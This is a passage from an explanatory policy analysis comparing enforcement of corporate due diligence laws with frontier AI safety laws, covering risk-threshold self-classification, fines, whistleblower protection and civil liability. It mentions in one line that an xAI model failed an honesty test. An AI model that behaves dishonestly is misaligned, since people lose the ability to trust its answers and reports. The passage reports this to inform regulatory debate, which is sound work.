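Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known kinds of weapon and a higher one for new kinds. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement but doubted that this kind of testing would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

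On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met another threshold, for AI that speeds up AI progress. It did so in an amended S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

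There is a good case for counting expectations, because tests of current models may confirm a danger only once it has arrived, when it may be too late to prepare. The EU's notification duty similarly starts when a provider learns that a model will cross the computing threshold. But someone can check the planned size of a training run, while a forecast of research progress depends heavily on judgement. A less cautious developer could keep forecasting slower progress and never meet a threshold based on such forecasts.

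Anthropic also faced outside scrutiny from METR, which disagreed with the company about its early warning threshold. On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up. Anthropic made its announcement five days later, though the timing does not show that METR changed the company's mind. The announcement relied on expectations, so Anthropic avoided conceding that its current models had met the threshold.

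A developer that says its model has met a risk threshold is usually more believable than one that says it hasn't, because meeting a threshold tends to bring extra duties. The size of the difference depends on how burdensome those duties are. Holden Karnofsky argued for loosening Anthropic's promise to pause training because people find it easier to admit a threshold has been met when less depends on it. The November announcement fits his argument, but it is weak evidence because it is only one case.

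The type of document may also have mattered. A lawyer who would cut an admission from a human rights report has good reason to put it in a share prospectus, because investors can sue over a risk the company didn't disclose.

### When employers decide whether a law covers them

New York City has tested self-classification on a larger group of companies. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines as a group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), the employer must publish a summary of the audit on its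 website and notify job candidates.

The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if, for example, the employer gives its output more weight than any other factor. An employer that gives a score and an interview equal weight can therefore decide that the law does not apply, and it does not have to tell anyone. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* calls employers' discretion over whether the law covers them "unfettered", and cites research that found only 19 published audits in the first six months.

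A separate search had similar results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates.

Fewer than 5% of these employers had posted an audit, but nobody can say how many of the rest broke the law. Some may not use hiring software. Others may use it and have concluded, honestly or not, that a recruiter's judgement counts for at least as much as the software's output. Someone looking at their websites could not tell either group from employers that ignored the law.

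A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, found that the city's own checks had missed potential violations. The city department responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints about automated hiring tools and had received only two, probably because rejected applicants are unlikely to know how much weight an employer gave to a score.

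The EU's rules should work better in one respect, because a provider that claims an exemption has to register in a database. But a provider that decides its product has no listed use is as hard to detect as an employer in New York that discloses nothing.

### Britain's missing list

A clear threshold does not solve this problem if nobody knows which companies are above it. The turnover limit in the UK's Modern Slavery Act leaves little room for interpretation, but the government publishes no list of the companies that must make a statement. Its registry shows only the organisations that have filed one, so a company that should have filed and didn't does not appear.

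To find companies that broke a due diligence law by publishing nothing, researchers must first build their own list of the companies it covers. Young and Gad could count the companies that had published nothing only because they started with ones they knew the law covered. Without such a list, it was unclear whether there were fewer American conflict minerals filings than forecast in the first year because companies broke the rules or because the forecast was wrong.

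The AI Act partly avoids this for the most advanced models by requiring the Commission to publish a list of those with systemic risk. The public can then see which models the Commission considers covered and ask about any that are missing.

### Remedies for misclassification

Lawmakers can leave less to interpretation by using a bright-line trigger, a fact that settles the classification. For example, a rule might classify hiring software as high-risk if it removes applicants or orders them by anything other than name or date. That would settle the disagreement over the CV software. It would also cover some harmless products, and companies would design others to stay just outside it, much as a developer might stop a training run just below 10^25 operations. A bright line is therefore most useful when the triggering fact is closely connected to the harm.

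Where judgement is unavoidable, a register of exemptions lets outsiders see who has claimed one. The EU could make its register more useful by restoring the summary of reasons for each exemption, though providers might fill it with boilerplate. Germany's supply chain questionnaire suggests that it would be better to ask direct questions, such as "Does the system affect the order in which a recruiter sees applicants?" A false answer would be easier to expose than a vague paragraph, and a regulator could use the answers to choose which systems to examine.

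Regulators should also check some exemptions at random. Suppose a register contains 1,000 exemptions and 10% are wrong. A random sample of 50 would contain five wrong ones on average, with only about a 0.5% chance of containing none. Even a small team could discover whether misclassification was widespread, provided it could recognise a wrong exemption. Complaints cannot provide such an estimate because they depend on who happens to notice a problem. The sample should include products missing from the register, which officials could find through providers' advertising.

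Random checks make less sense for frontier models, which are few enough for a regulator to examine each one. The most useful remedy here is to require a developer that places a model below a threshold to publish its reasons and say what result would have changed its decision. If the tests were inconclusive, the developer would have to treat the model as having reached the threshold. This would sometimes impose safeguards on a harmless model, which could make it refuse legitimate questions from biologists, so the rule is easier to defend for mass-casualty weapons than for minor risks.

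The required reasons would have to be specific enough for another team to test. For example, a provider could report that chemistry graduates with the model did no better on a particular task than graduates without it, rather than saying only that it judged the model to be below the threshold.

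## What does public enforcement add?

Public enforcement means investigations, orders and fines by a regulator or attorney general. Regulators have done little of it under the due diligence laws, and the few known fines went to companies that had published no report or had answered a request late. Maximum penalties under the frontier AI laws range from $1 million in California to 3% of worldwide turnover in the EU, but no regulator appears to have imposed a penalty yet.

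### What a regulator has to prove

Suppose a clothing brand has to report on how it inspects its 40 factories. If it publishes nothing, an official can confirm the breach by checking its website. If it claims to have inspected all 40 but visited only 12, the official needs the inspection records or an employee willing to talk to prove the claim false.

The hardest case is a brand that did visit all 40 but sent untrained staff who never spoke to a worker. Its report may be entirely true, so the official has to show that a reasonable company would have done more, and the brand's lawyers can dispute what "reasonable" means. Missing reports are therefore the easiest breach to punish, though they are seldom the most harmful.

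### Britain and Australia

The British government can ask a court to order a company to publish its modern slavery statement. It has never used this power, according to Travers Smith's *Modern Slavery Act*. Such an order would have achieved little, because a company could comply by publishing a statement that covered none of the suggested topics. The 12 listed companies that Young and Gad found without a statement risked only embarrassment.

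Australia's act has no civil or criminal penalty for a company that fails to report (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The government can publish the names of companies that ignore its requests, along with what officials had asked them to fix (ALFA International). Australian statements still improved between the first and second years, so companies can get better at reporting without the threat of a fine.

### Norway's two fines

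Norway's Consumer Authority, Forbrukertilsynet (2024), issued the first fine under the country's Transparency Act in September 2024. It fined Lager 157, a Swedish clothing chain, NOK 450,000, or about €38,500 according to Harris (2024) in *ESG*, for twice failing to answer questions from the public on time. One request came from a campaign group and the other from someone doing schoolwork, and the authority reasoned that companies must answer anyone who asks.

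The fine against Lager 157 lasted less than five months before the appeal body, the Market Council, revoked it. The law allows fines for "repeated" breaches, which the council thought could mean either two breaches or more than two. Because a fine is a punishment, the council gave the company the benefit of the doubt (DLA Piper, *Markedsrådet revoked the fine against Lager 157*, 2025). It also saw fines as a fallback for when other methods had failed, whereas Lager 157 had taken steps to comply after the first complaint.

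The authority had warned six other companies that it would fine them for publishing no report in 2023 or 2024. The ruling led it to drop all six cases because each company had missed two reports, according to Forbrukertilsynet's *Årsrapport 2025*.

In January 2026 Forbrukertilsynet tried again, fining Clockwork Bemanning, which supplies workers to building sites, NOK 150,000 for missing three reporting deadlines. The fine was 0.3% of the company's turnover. The legal maximum was NOK 25 million or 4% of turnover, whichever was higher. The decision, *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr for brudd på åpenhetsloven* (2026), shows how much work even a simple breach can involve. Officials first checked the company's website in September 2023, then sent emails and letters and checked again several times. The company replied that a recruiter who did not know Norwegian had taken an email for a scam, and that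 it had never seen the letters. More than two years of guidance had produced no report, but the company published one within two weeks of being formally warned of a fine.

Few Norwegian companies face such a warning. Forbrukerrådet (2026), the country's Consumer Council, cites a count by the news site E24 of 664 cases from 2018 to 2021 in which the authority found a breach of the laws it enforced. The authority issued fines in 14 of them, about 2%. Those cases predate the Transparency Act, but the council thinks the pattern has continued.

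The authority does sometimes judge the quality of a company's answer, which is harder than checking whether the company answered. When someone asked the postal company Posten for a list of suppliers, officials examined its reply and decided that it had explained its measures well enough without the list, according to the law firm Schjødt.

### Retreat in Germany and the United States

Germany gave its regulator much stronger powers. The Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control can investigate on its own initiative or when an affected person complains, and the act allows fines of up to 2% of worldwide turnover for the largest companies. But the office excused late reports until the end of 2025, and it does not appear to have announced any fines before the economics ministry told it to pursue only "serious" violations.

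In theory, that instruction could shift officials' attention from companies' paperwork to their conduct. But the department is understaffed, and the pending bill would abolish the reports that help officials decide where to look. Officials would then depend more on complaints, which workers in other countries can file only if they know that a German office exists and might help.

The United States relaxed enforcement of only one part of its conflict minerals rule. A federal court had held that forcing companies to declare that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" violated their freedom of speech. In April 2017 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced that they would not recommend action against companies that left out the due diligence part of their filings.

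Most companies in GAO's 2023 sample had still carried out due diligence, perhaps because customers expected it or because the systems were already in place. But the sample leaves out companies that stopped filing, and there were fewer filings than in 2014.

| | Missing or late information | False information | Inadequate due diligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | No injunction sought | No known case | No duty to carry it out |
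| Australia | No penalty in the act | No penalty in the act | No duty to carry it out |
| Norway | Two fines, one of them overturned | No known fine | No known fine |
| Germany | Late reports excused until the end of 2025 | No known fine | No known fine; only "serious" violations pursued since September 2025 |
| US, conflict minerals | No known penalty | No known penalty | Staff stopped seeking enforcement in 2017 |

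France has no regulator for its vigilance law and relies on private parties to go to court.

### The British and Australian reforms of 2026

Both countries now plan to introduce penalties. The British proposals are in the Immigration and Asylum Bill, which the government introduced on 30 June 2026. The bill reached the House of Lords on 18 November, according to the Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026).

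Companies would have to cover the six topics that are optional in a statement today. They would have to publish the statement within six months of the end of their financial year, and the person signing it would have to declare that it was accurate to the best of their knowledge. The maximum penalty would be £1 million or 1% of turnover, whichever was higher, though Travers Smith expects the first fines to be far lower.

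Under the bill, a company could still admit to having no policy on a topic, as long as it explained why. Osborne Clarke notes that the bill does not require due diligence. It therefore targets missing, incomplete and perhaps knowingly false statements, and a company that truthfully describes weak measures would have little to fear. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner (2026) welcomed the changes but wanted them to go further, warning that Britain was becoming a "dumping ground" for goods made with forced labour.

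Much also depends on rules that ministers have not written, including those on who would impose the fines. CMS's *Significant reforms to modern slavery reporting requirements* reports that companies would first receive a warning and a chance to respond. The government could leave the changes unused for years after the bill passes.

In July 2026 Australia announced plans for civil penalties for breaking its existing reporting rules and a new crime of failing to prevent modern slavery. The Attorney-General's Department's *Strengthening Australia’s legislative response to modern slavery in supply chains* (2026), a consultation paper published in August, sets out how the crime might work.

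Prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that forced labour or a similar offence occurred, and that it was connected to what the company bought and possibly to the company's own conduct. Under most options, they would not have to prove that the company knew. The company could defend itself by showing that it had probably taken "reasonable steps" to prevent the abuse. One option for the maximum fine is 100,000 penalty units, which Corrs Chambers Westgarth values at A$36.4 million. That is more than a third of annual revenue for the smallest companies covered.

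This would penalise inadequate conduct, a kind of breach that regulators have rarely acted on. Prosecutors would not need to convict the person responsible, but they would still have to prove what happened in a factory abroad, which will be difficult. The defence could also encourage companies to comply only on paper. A minister would publish guidance on reasonable steps, and following it could count as evidence in the company's favour. Courts might then focus on whether the company had the recommended policies, as Lauren Edelman saw American judges do with civil rights law.

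Kelly (2026), in *“Red tape”: Modern Slavery Act overhaul worries industry*, reports the Business Council of Australia's argument that criminal penalties put paperwork ahead of fixing the problem. Walk Free (2026), by contrast, argues that due diligence duties work only if companies face real consequences for ignoring them. In *Proposed modern slavery reforms to reshape corporate compliance obligations*, the lawyers Phillips, Ryan and Harvey (2026) warn that companies may avoid risky places, as some German importers seem to have done, unless the guidance makes clear how far down the supply chain they must look.

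In *Consultation to strengthen Australia's modern slavery framework*, Attorney-General Rowland (2026) promised incentives for prevention "without prescriptive compliance obligations". The consultation closed on 25 September, and the government has not yet made the proposals law.

### Penalties and alleged breaches in AI

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. New York's RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model can face a fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

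The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and, if necessary, have the model withdrawn from the market. No fine appears to have become public in the first four months, which is a short time for an EU investigation.

California's SB 53 has already had a test case of sorts. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI thought its framework required extra safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty appears to have followed.

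The Norwegian appeal suggests why such a case would be difficult. If an American court also resolved doubts in favour of the company facing punishment, a developer could benefit from having written a vague framework.

The attorney general might also have to show that SB 53 covers the company. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only developer publicly known to exceed both the computing and revenue thresholds for the main duties, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Others may well have exceeded them without publishing the figures. Timing also protects some companies. For example, xAI had already released the model that failed its honesty test when SB 53 took effect.

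### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, may turn out to be the most active American enforcer, even though it has no AI safety law to enforce. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and Anthropic reportedly expected that the investigation might force changes to its models' design (Axios, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

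An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing. But a deception case would address false reports, which regulators have largely ignored under the supply chain laws. If a company says it tests every model for a certain danger, the FTC, unlike journalists, can demand internal records and compare them with that statement.

Deception cases work best against specific claims. A promise to take "appropriate" measures is hard to prove false, so these cases could give lawyers another reason to prefer vague language. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain a binding order on the company's future conduct and seek penalties if the company breaks it.

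### Employees as a source of evidence

A regulator without a subpoena often has to rely on insiders to learn that a report is false. SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation, depending on who they are and what they report.

California's general labour law protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53 to the authorities, including a misleading safety statement or an incident the company failed to report. Employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents can also report a danger that breaks no law, if it is specific, substantial and the result of a catastrophic risk. When these employees use a large developer's anonymous internal channel, the developer must update them monthly on its response and brief its board every quarter.

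LawAI considers this a real improvement but finds several gaps. The law doesn't protect outside evaluators or contractors, although developers often hire contractors to attack models in search of weaknesses. It also sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, and an engineer who has found a flaw can rarely predict the number of victims. LawAI also doubts that a report would lead to action, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when a company has broken no law.

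Lawmakers narrowed SB 53's whistleblower protection in September 2025, shortly before the bill passed, according to San Francisco Public Press. Earlier drafts had covered contractors and board members. The article says the final law generally protects employees only after harm has occurred, with an exception for predicted catastrophes. That understates the protection, because the law also covers employees who report a violation, such as a false safety statement, that hurt no one. Tech Policy Press criticizes SB 53 for lacking a proper set of remedies, but LawAI notes that existing labour law lets employees sue for damages and shifts the burden of proof to the employer.

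Supporters of the narrower version had reasons too. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told San Francisco Public Press that if too many people qualified for the protection, more of them might use it unfairly against companies. Developers also wanted to protect trade secrets. This is a better argument for controlling where employees can take information than for excluding contractors. The California Legislature exempted protected employees' reports from public records requests, so a report to the attorney general need not reveal a trade secret to a competitor.

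The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, a trivial sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The threat of a lawsuit may deter the company more, but neither penalty necessarily helps an employee whose wealth is in company shares. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told the US Senate in 2024 that departing staff risked losing their equity unless they agreed not to criticise the company. SB 53 does not mention such agreements.

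### When does a fine pay for compliance?

In the simplest model of deterrence, a company gains by complying when compliance costs less than the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in revenue could meet a duty by spending $5 million on outside tests. A $1 million penalty would be 0.005% of its revenue, while a fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million.

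The table assumes a 2% chance of a fine, which is the share of breaches found by Norwegian officials that led to one. This estimate is high because it leaves out breaches that officials never found.

| Fine | Share of revenue | Expected cost at a 2% chance | Chance at which $5 million of tests pays for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, California's maximum | 0.005% | $20,000 | Never, for a single violation |
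| $3 million, New York's maximum for a later violation | 0.015% | $60,000 | Never, for a single violation |
| $60 million, the same share of turnover as Clockwork Bemanning's fine | 0.3% | $1.2 million | 8.3% |
| $600 million, the EU's maximum at 3% | 3% | $12 million | 0.8% |

On these numbers, California's fine would be too small to make the tests worth paying for, even if the developer were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum fine would be large enough, but regulators rarely impose the maximum. If the European Commission fined companies as lightly as Norway fined Clockwork Bemanning, the tests would again cost more than the expected fine.

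Raising the chance of a fine may be easier than raising the fine. With a $60 million fine, a regulator that penalised one breach in ten would make the tests worthwhile, and better whistleblower protection could help it find those breaches.

### What the calculation leaves out

Companies also care about their reputations. In She's study, suppliers' conduct improved under California's supply chain law even though the law imposes no fines. A finding that a developer had lied about safety could cost it far more than $1 million in lost business. But a breach damages a company's reputation only if people learn about it, and much of the evidence about AI models is secret.

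A court order can cost a company more than a fine because it may require the company to change its product or delay a release. Losing access to a market can cost even more. If the developer in the example earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, each month without access would cost it about $330 million. Regulators may hesitate to block a product over a minor breach, since customers would lose it too.

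Market access also matters to governments. The United States imposed tariffs on countries, including Australia, that it said did not enforce bans on importing goods made with forced labour. Walk Free suggested that Australia's reform might reduce the proposed rate from 12.5% to 10%. The prospect of a lower tariff may help explain why the Australian government proposed a crime that its own 2023 review had not recommended.

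The simple model also assumes that a company has calculated the odds and chosen to break the law. Clockwork Bemanning says an email was mistaken for a scam. If that is true, the company made no such calculation. For such companies, a clear reminder may be more effective than a larger fine.

The calculation is hardest to apply when the company produces the evidence against itself. Heavy fines for problems that a developer finds and records could discourage it from testing. Australia is considering one response, deferred prosecution agreements, under which prosecutors hold off prosecuting a company if it meets agreed conditions. The Attorney-General's Department hopes the agreements would encourage companies to come forward. An AI regulator could similarly reduce the penalty for a developer that promptly reports its own breach, and keep the largest fines for those that conceal test results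 or fail to run the tests they promised.

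## What does civil liability add?

Civil liability lets private parties sue for compensation or a court order, and France relies on it to enforce its vigilance law. French courts have ordered La Poste and TotalEnergies to fill gaps in their vigilance plans, and in March 2026 a court awarded damages under the law for the first time. But the cases took years, and the damages went to only six workers. AI developers can face similar claims under ordinary tort law, which covers compensation for harm, though causation will often be harder to prove.

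### How a French case works

Anyone with a legal interest, such as a trade union or a campaign group, can take action to make a company correct its vigilance plan. They must first send the company a formal notice to comply with the law. If it still falls short after three months, they can ask the court to order it to comply, and the judge can add a financial penalty for delay. The law also allows an urgent application to the president of the court.

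Compensation requires a separate claim. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Jugement du 12 mars 2026 dans l’affaire dite « Yves Rocher »* (2026) quotes the provision that makes a company that breaches its vigilance duties liable for the harm that meeting them would have prevented. Claimants must prove fault, harm and a causal link. A poor plan and harm to workers do not by themselves prove the causal link, because the workers might have suffered under a good plan too.

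Many early cases failed over the formal notice. When the law firm Morgan Lewis published *The First French Court Rulings on the Duty of Vigilance* (2024), seven years after the law passed, it knew of only one claim that a court had declared admissible. Three cases have since produced important rulings.

| Company | Formal notice | Lawsuit | Ruling | Time from notice to ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
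| La Poste | By October 2020, repeated in December 2020 and May 2021 | December 2021 | December 2023, appeal June 2025 | At least 3 years 2 months, or 4 years 8 months with the appeal |
| TotalEnergies | June 2019 | January 2020 | June 2026, now under appeal | 7 years |
| Yves Rocher | April 2020 | March 2022 | March 2026 | 5 years 11 months |

### How specific must a risk map be?

After the union SUD PTT sent its first notice, the French postal company La Poste replied that it had met all its obligations. La Poste later made some changes, but the union thought the company's due diligence plan still fell short, according to the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris's *Décision du 05 Décembre 2023* (2023). The court agreed and ordered La Poste to add a risk map that identified, analysed and ranked its risks.

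In June 2025 the Paris appeal court (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2025) confirmed that La Poste had to complete four of the five compulsory parts of its plan, including the risk map. The French law firm Gide reports that the map had been too general. Gide concludes that judges will examine a plan's substance as well as its form, but that companies keep their discretion over strategy.

A hypothetical risk map that lists "health and safety of subcontractors" would fit almost any company. If it instead ranked night-shift parcel drivers above office cleaners and explained why, a union could dispute the ranking or the reasons for it. The ranking also affects the rest of the plan, because a company cannot sensibly choose which suppliers to check until it has worked out where its worst risks are.

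La Poste (2025) responded that the appeal ruling had no practical effect because the company had already carried out the orders it did not contest. If so, the 2023 ruling had at least changed the plan.

### TotalEnergies and its customers' emissions

The TotalEnergies case was about what belongs in a plan. The oil and gas company's risk map included greenhouse gases from its own operations but left out those from customers burning its fuel, which make up most of its "Scope 3" (indirect) emissions. By the company's own figures, its operations emitted the equivalent of 34 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, compared with 342 million tonnes for Scope 3, so the plan covered about 9% of the total.

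In *Jugement rendu le 25 Juin 2026* (2026), the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris held that climate risks fall under the vigilance law and that Scope 3 emissions belong in TotalEnergies' vigilance plan. It reasoned that once a company extracts and sells a barrel of oil, someone will inevitably burn it, and that TotalEnergies can influence how much of its customers' energy comes from oil and gas. The court gave the company six months from formal delivery of the judgment to add these emissions to its risk map, along with measures to address them. It did not impose a penalty for delay.

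The campaign groups and the City of Paris had wanted much more, including cuts in oil and gas production and an end to new projects. The court held that the vigilance law does not let a judge set a company's targets or dictate detailed measures. A judge can check only whether the company's own measures are reasonable, concrete and suited to the risks, and whether the company carries them out. The court postponed that check until it has the new plan, and a procedural hearing is due on 21 January 2027. It also postponed a claim under a separate law on ecological damage, which lets judges order reasonable preventive measures.

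Both sides welcomed parts of the ruling. On the day it was issued, TotalEnergies (2026) noted "with satisfaction" that the court had not restricted its oil and gas projects. Notre Affaire à Tous (2026), one of the campaign groups, stressed that the court could still order specific measures later. Given what the court said about its powers, such an order seems unlikely under the vigilance law, but it remains possible under the ecological damage claim.

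TotalEnergies also said it would fill the gap with material from its existing sustainability report. The court may therefore receive text the company had already published, and the January hearing will begin to show whether this is enough.

TotalEnergies (2026) decided in July to appeal. It argues that climate change is mainly a matter for states, a view the public prosecutor shared, and that a company cannot control whether a motorist drives a petrol car. The appeal does not suspend the order, according to Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026).

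### The first damages

In 2018 a Turkish subsidiary of the cosmetics group Yves Rocher dismissed more than 130 workers who had joined the union Petrol-Is. Eighty-one former employees, the union and two French campaign groups sued the parent company. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Jugement rendu le 12 Mars 2026* (2026) awarded compensation to only six of the workers.

The court rejected 72 of the claims because those workers had accepted a settlement from the subsidiary in 2019. The parent company had not signed the settlement but could still rely on it. Of the other nine workers, one had already won a case in Turkey and could not prove any further harm. Two had supplied only identity cards, with no account of how they lost their jobs.

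The remaining six received €8,000 each. The men had asked for €45,000 and the women for €70,000, partly for sex discrimination and for harm to their health and safety, which the court found they had not proved. The union received €40,000 and the campaign groups a symbolic €1 each. Clifford Chance's *French court awards first-ever damages under the French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026) calls the compensation "very limited".

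The six workers proved fault by showing that the group's plans for 2017 and 2018 analysed risks at suppliers but not at its own subsidiaries. To prove causation, they had to show that the company could have foreseen and stopped the dismissals. Much of the evidence came from the company. Before it bought the Turkish business in 2012, consultants had warned it that employers in Turkey tried to keep unions out, and had named Petrol-Is as the likely union. In April 2018 managers exchanged emails about a possible 40% rise in labour costs. The company also argued that it had reacted as soon as it learned of the crisis, which the court took as an admission that it had the power to intervene.

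Yves Rocher argued that Turkish law applied and that the workers had missed its two-year time limit. The court applied French law instead, because it found that parliament had meant the vigilance law to cover harm abroad.

### What the lawsuits achieved

Court rulings have begun to make a vague duty more specific. A risk map must now rank risks by severity, include subsidiaries and, at least until the TotalEnergies appeal, cover some of the harm customers cause with a company's products. Bright, da Graça Pires and Jouen's *The Yves Rocher Judgment* describes that ruling as building on the one against La Poste. Verfassungsblog's *Corporate Duty of Vigilance in Climate Litigation* (2026) predicts that judges will keep developing the standard case by case, widening the duty but remaining reluctant to tell companies how to meet it.

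Other companies can learn from these rulings without being sued. For example, Debevoise advises companies with large indirect emissions to check their risk maps. No regulator in Norway or Germany has produced a comparable body of public decisions on what adequate due diligence involves.

The lawsuits did much less for the people harmed. The six Turkish workers waited about seven years or more after losing their jobs. By then the group had sold the subsidiary, so the claimants had dropped their request for a better plan. In the TotalEnergies case, the parties spent more than four years disputing which court should hear it and who was entitled to sue. Meanwhile, the company published six new plans, all without the disputed emissions.

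### Does liability make companies write less?

In Wielga's imagined meeting, the lawyer cut abuses from a draft report because someone could use them in court. The TotalEnergies case partly supports that concern. The company argued that it had no control over its customers' emissions, but the court pointed out that the company had publicly acknowledged having ways to influence them. Debevoise now advises companies to keep their vigilance plans, sustainability reports and climate promises consistent, which a cautious company could do by claiming less influence in all of them.

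But both companies lost because of what they had left out of their plans. TotalEnergies had omitted its customers' emissions, and Yves Rocher had omitted its subsidiaries. A separate reporting law also required TotalEnergies to publish its Scope 3 emissions figure. Liability therefore gives companies a reason to cut voluntary claims, but less reason to cut required information if leaving it out is itself a breach.

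A comparison between countries is less clear, but Germany's direct questions explain the differences in reporting better than civil liability does. German companies in NomoGaia's sample were far more likely to report actual harm than French ones. This fits the objection, because people can sue French companies, while Germany's supply chain act states that a breach does not in itself create civil liability. But Norwegian companies reported harm almost as rarely as French ones, even though Norway's Transparency Act has no civil liability rule of its own.

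A more serious danger is that liability, like heavy fines, will lead companies to stop looking for problems. Yves Rocher's own audits became evidence against it, and the workers would have had fewer documents to use against a company that had commissioned no audits. But such a company could not easily have pleaded ignorance, because the court also cited published International Labour Organization reports on attacks on union rights in Turkey.

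No such public record exists for an unreleased AI model, so a developer that skips a test may leave claimants with almost no evidence. Lawmakers could make the most important tests compulsory and let courts presume that any missing results would have counted against the developer. American evidence law already protects companies that fix problems, because claimants generally cannot use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence.

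### Two European liability rules that disappeared

The EU's 2024 due diligence directive would have required every member state to let injured people claim compensation from a company that intentionally or negligently failed to prevent harm. Omnibus I removed this rule and left liability to national law. In the Yves Rocher case, the company noted that the omnibus proposal would also drop a requirement that national liability rules apply even when the harm occurred under another country's law. The six Turkish workers won because a French court, relying on French law, applied France's liability rules anyway, but courts elsewhere may not do the same.

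The European Commission also dropped a liability law written for AI. The AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in 2022, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, it would also have let courts presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so later that year.

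Some protection remains under the EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software, including AI, sold from 9 December 2026. Claimants will have to prove that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless, and courts can ease the burden of proof when a product is very complex. The rules cover death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses, such as wages lost because hiring software wrongly rejected someone.

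### What SB 53 leaves to tort law

California's SB 53 does not give people harmed by an AI model a new right to sue. Only the attorney general can seek the law's penalties for breaking its reporting rules. Victims have to rely on older law, mainly negligence (a failure to take reasonable care) and product liability.

American courts have started to apply this law to AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue negligence and product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

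A published safety framework could help either side in a negligence case. If a developer breaks a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards, and someone uses the model to make a weapon, victims could present the broken promise as evidence of carelessness. SB 53 may strengthen their case because it makes following the framework a legal duty. California courts can presume negligence when a company breaks a law meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, but it is unclear whether they would treat SB 53 as such a law.

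Keeping the promise would help the developer but would not rule out liability. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A jury could likewise find a developer's framework inadequate even if every other developer had a similar one.

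Vague promises may protect a developer from the attorney general, but they give it little evidence to show a jury that it was careful. A company that expects negligence claims has some reason to make specific promises, as long as it is confident it can keep them.

SB 53 also has no equivalent of the French formal notice. If researchers think a framework omits a serious risk, they cannot ask a court to order the developer to add it. California could create such a procedure, but it would work for AI only with much shorter deadlines. At the speed of the French cases, a developer would have replaced the model several times before the court ruled.

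### Responsibility for what users do

AI developers could argue much as TotalEnergies does about motorists, because users decide what to do with a model. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *TotalEnergies* (2026) reads the Paris ruling as a two-part test of how strong the causal link is between the company's product and the harm, and how far the company can influence what customers do.

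AI developers have a better defence than an oil company on the causal link, because oil is sold to be burned, whereas only a small share of a model's users will ever try to build a weapon or break into a hospital's computers. Their defence is often worse on influence. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse, watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, while an oil company cannot stop customers from burning fuel it has already sold. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of that influence, so its main chance to prevent the harm is the decision whether to publish.

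The French test determines which risks a company must include in its plan, not whether it must pay damages. Under a related test in American negligence law, a criminal's use of a company's product does not automatically excuse the company if it could have foreseen the crime and taken reasonable steps against it. A framework that lists biological weapons as a risk makes it hard for a developer to call such misuse unforeseeable. Developers cannot avoid this by leaving the risk out, because SB 53 and the EU code both require them to address it.

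### Proving that the model made the difference

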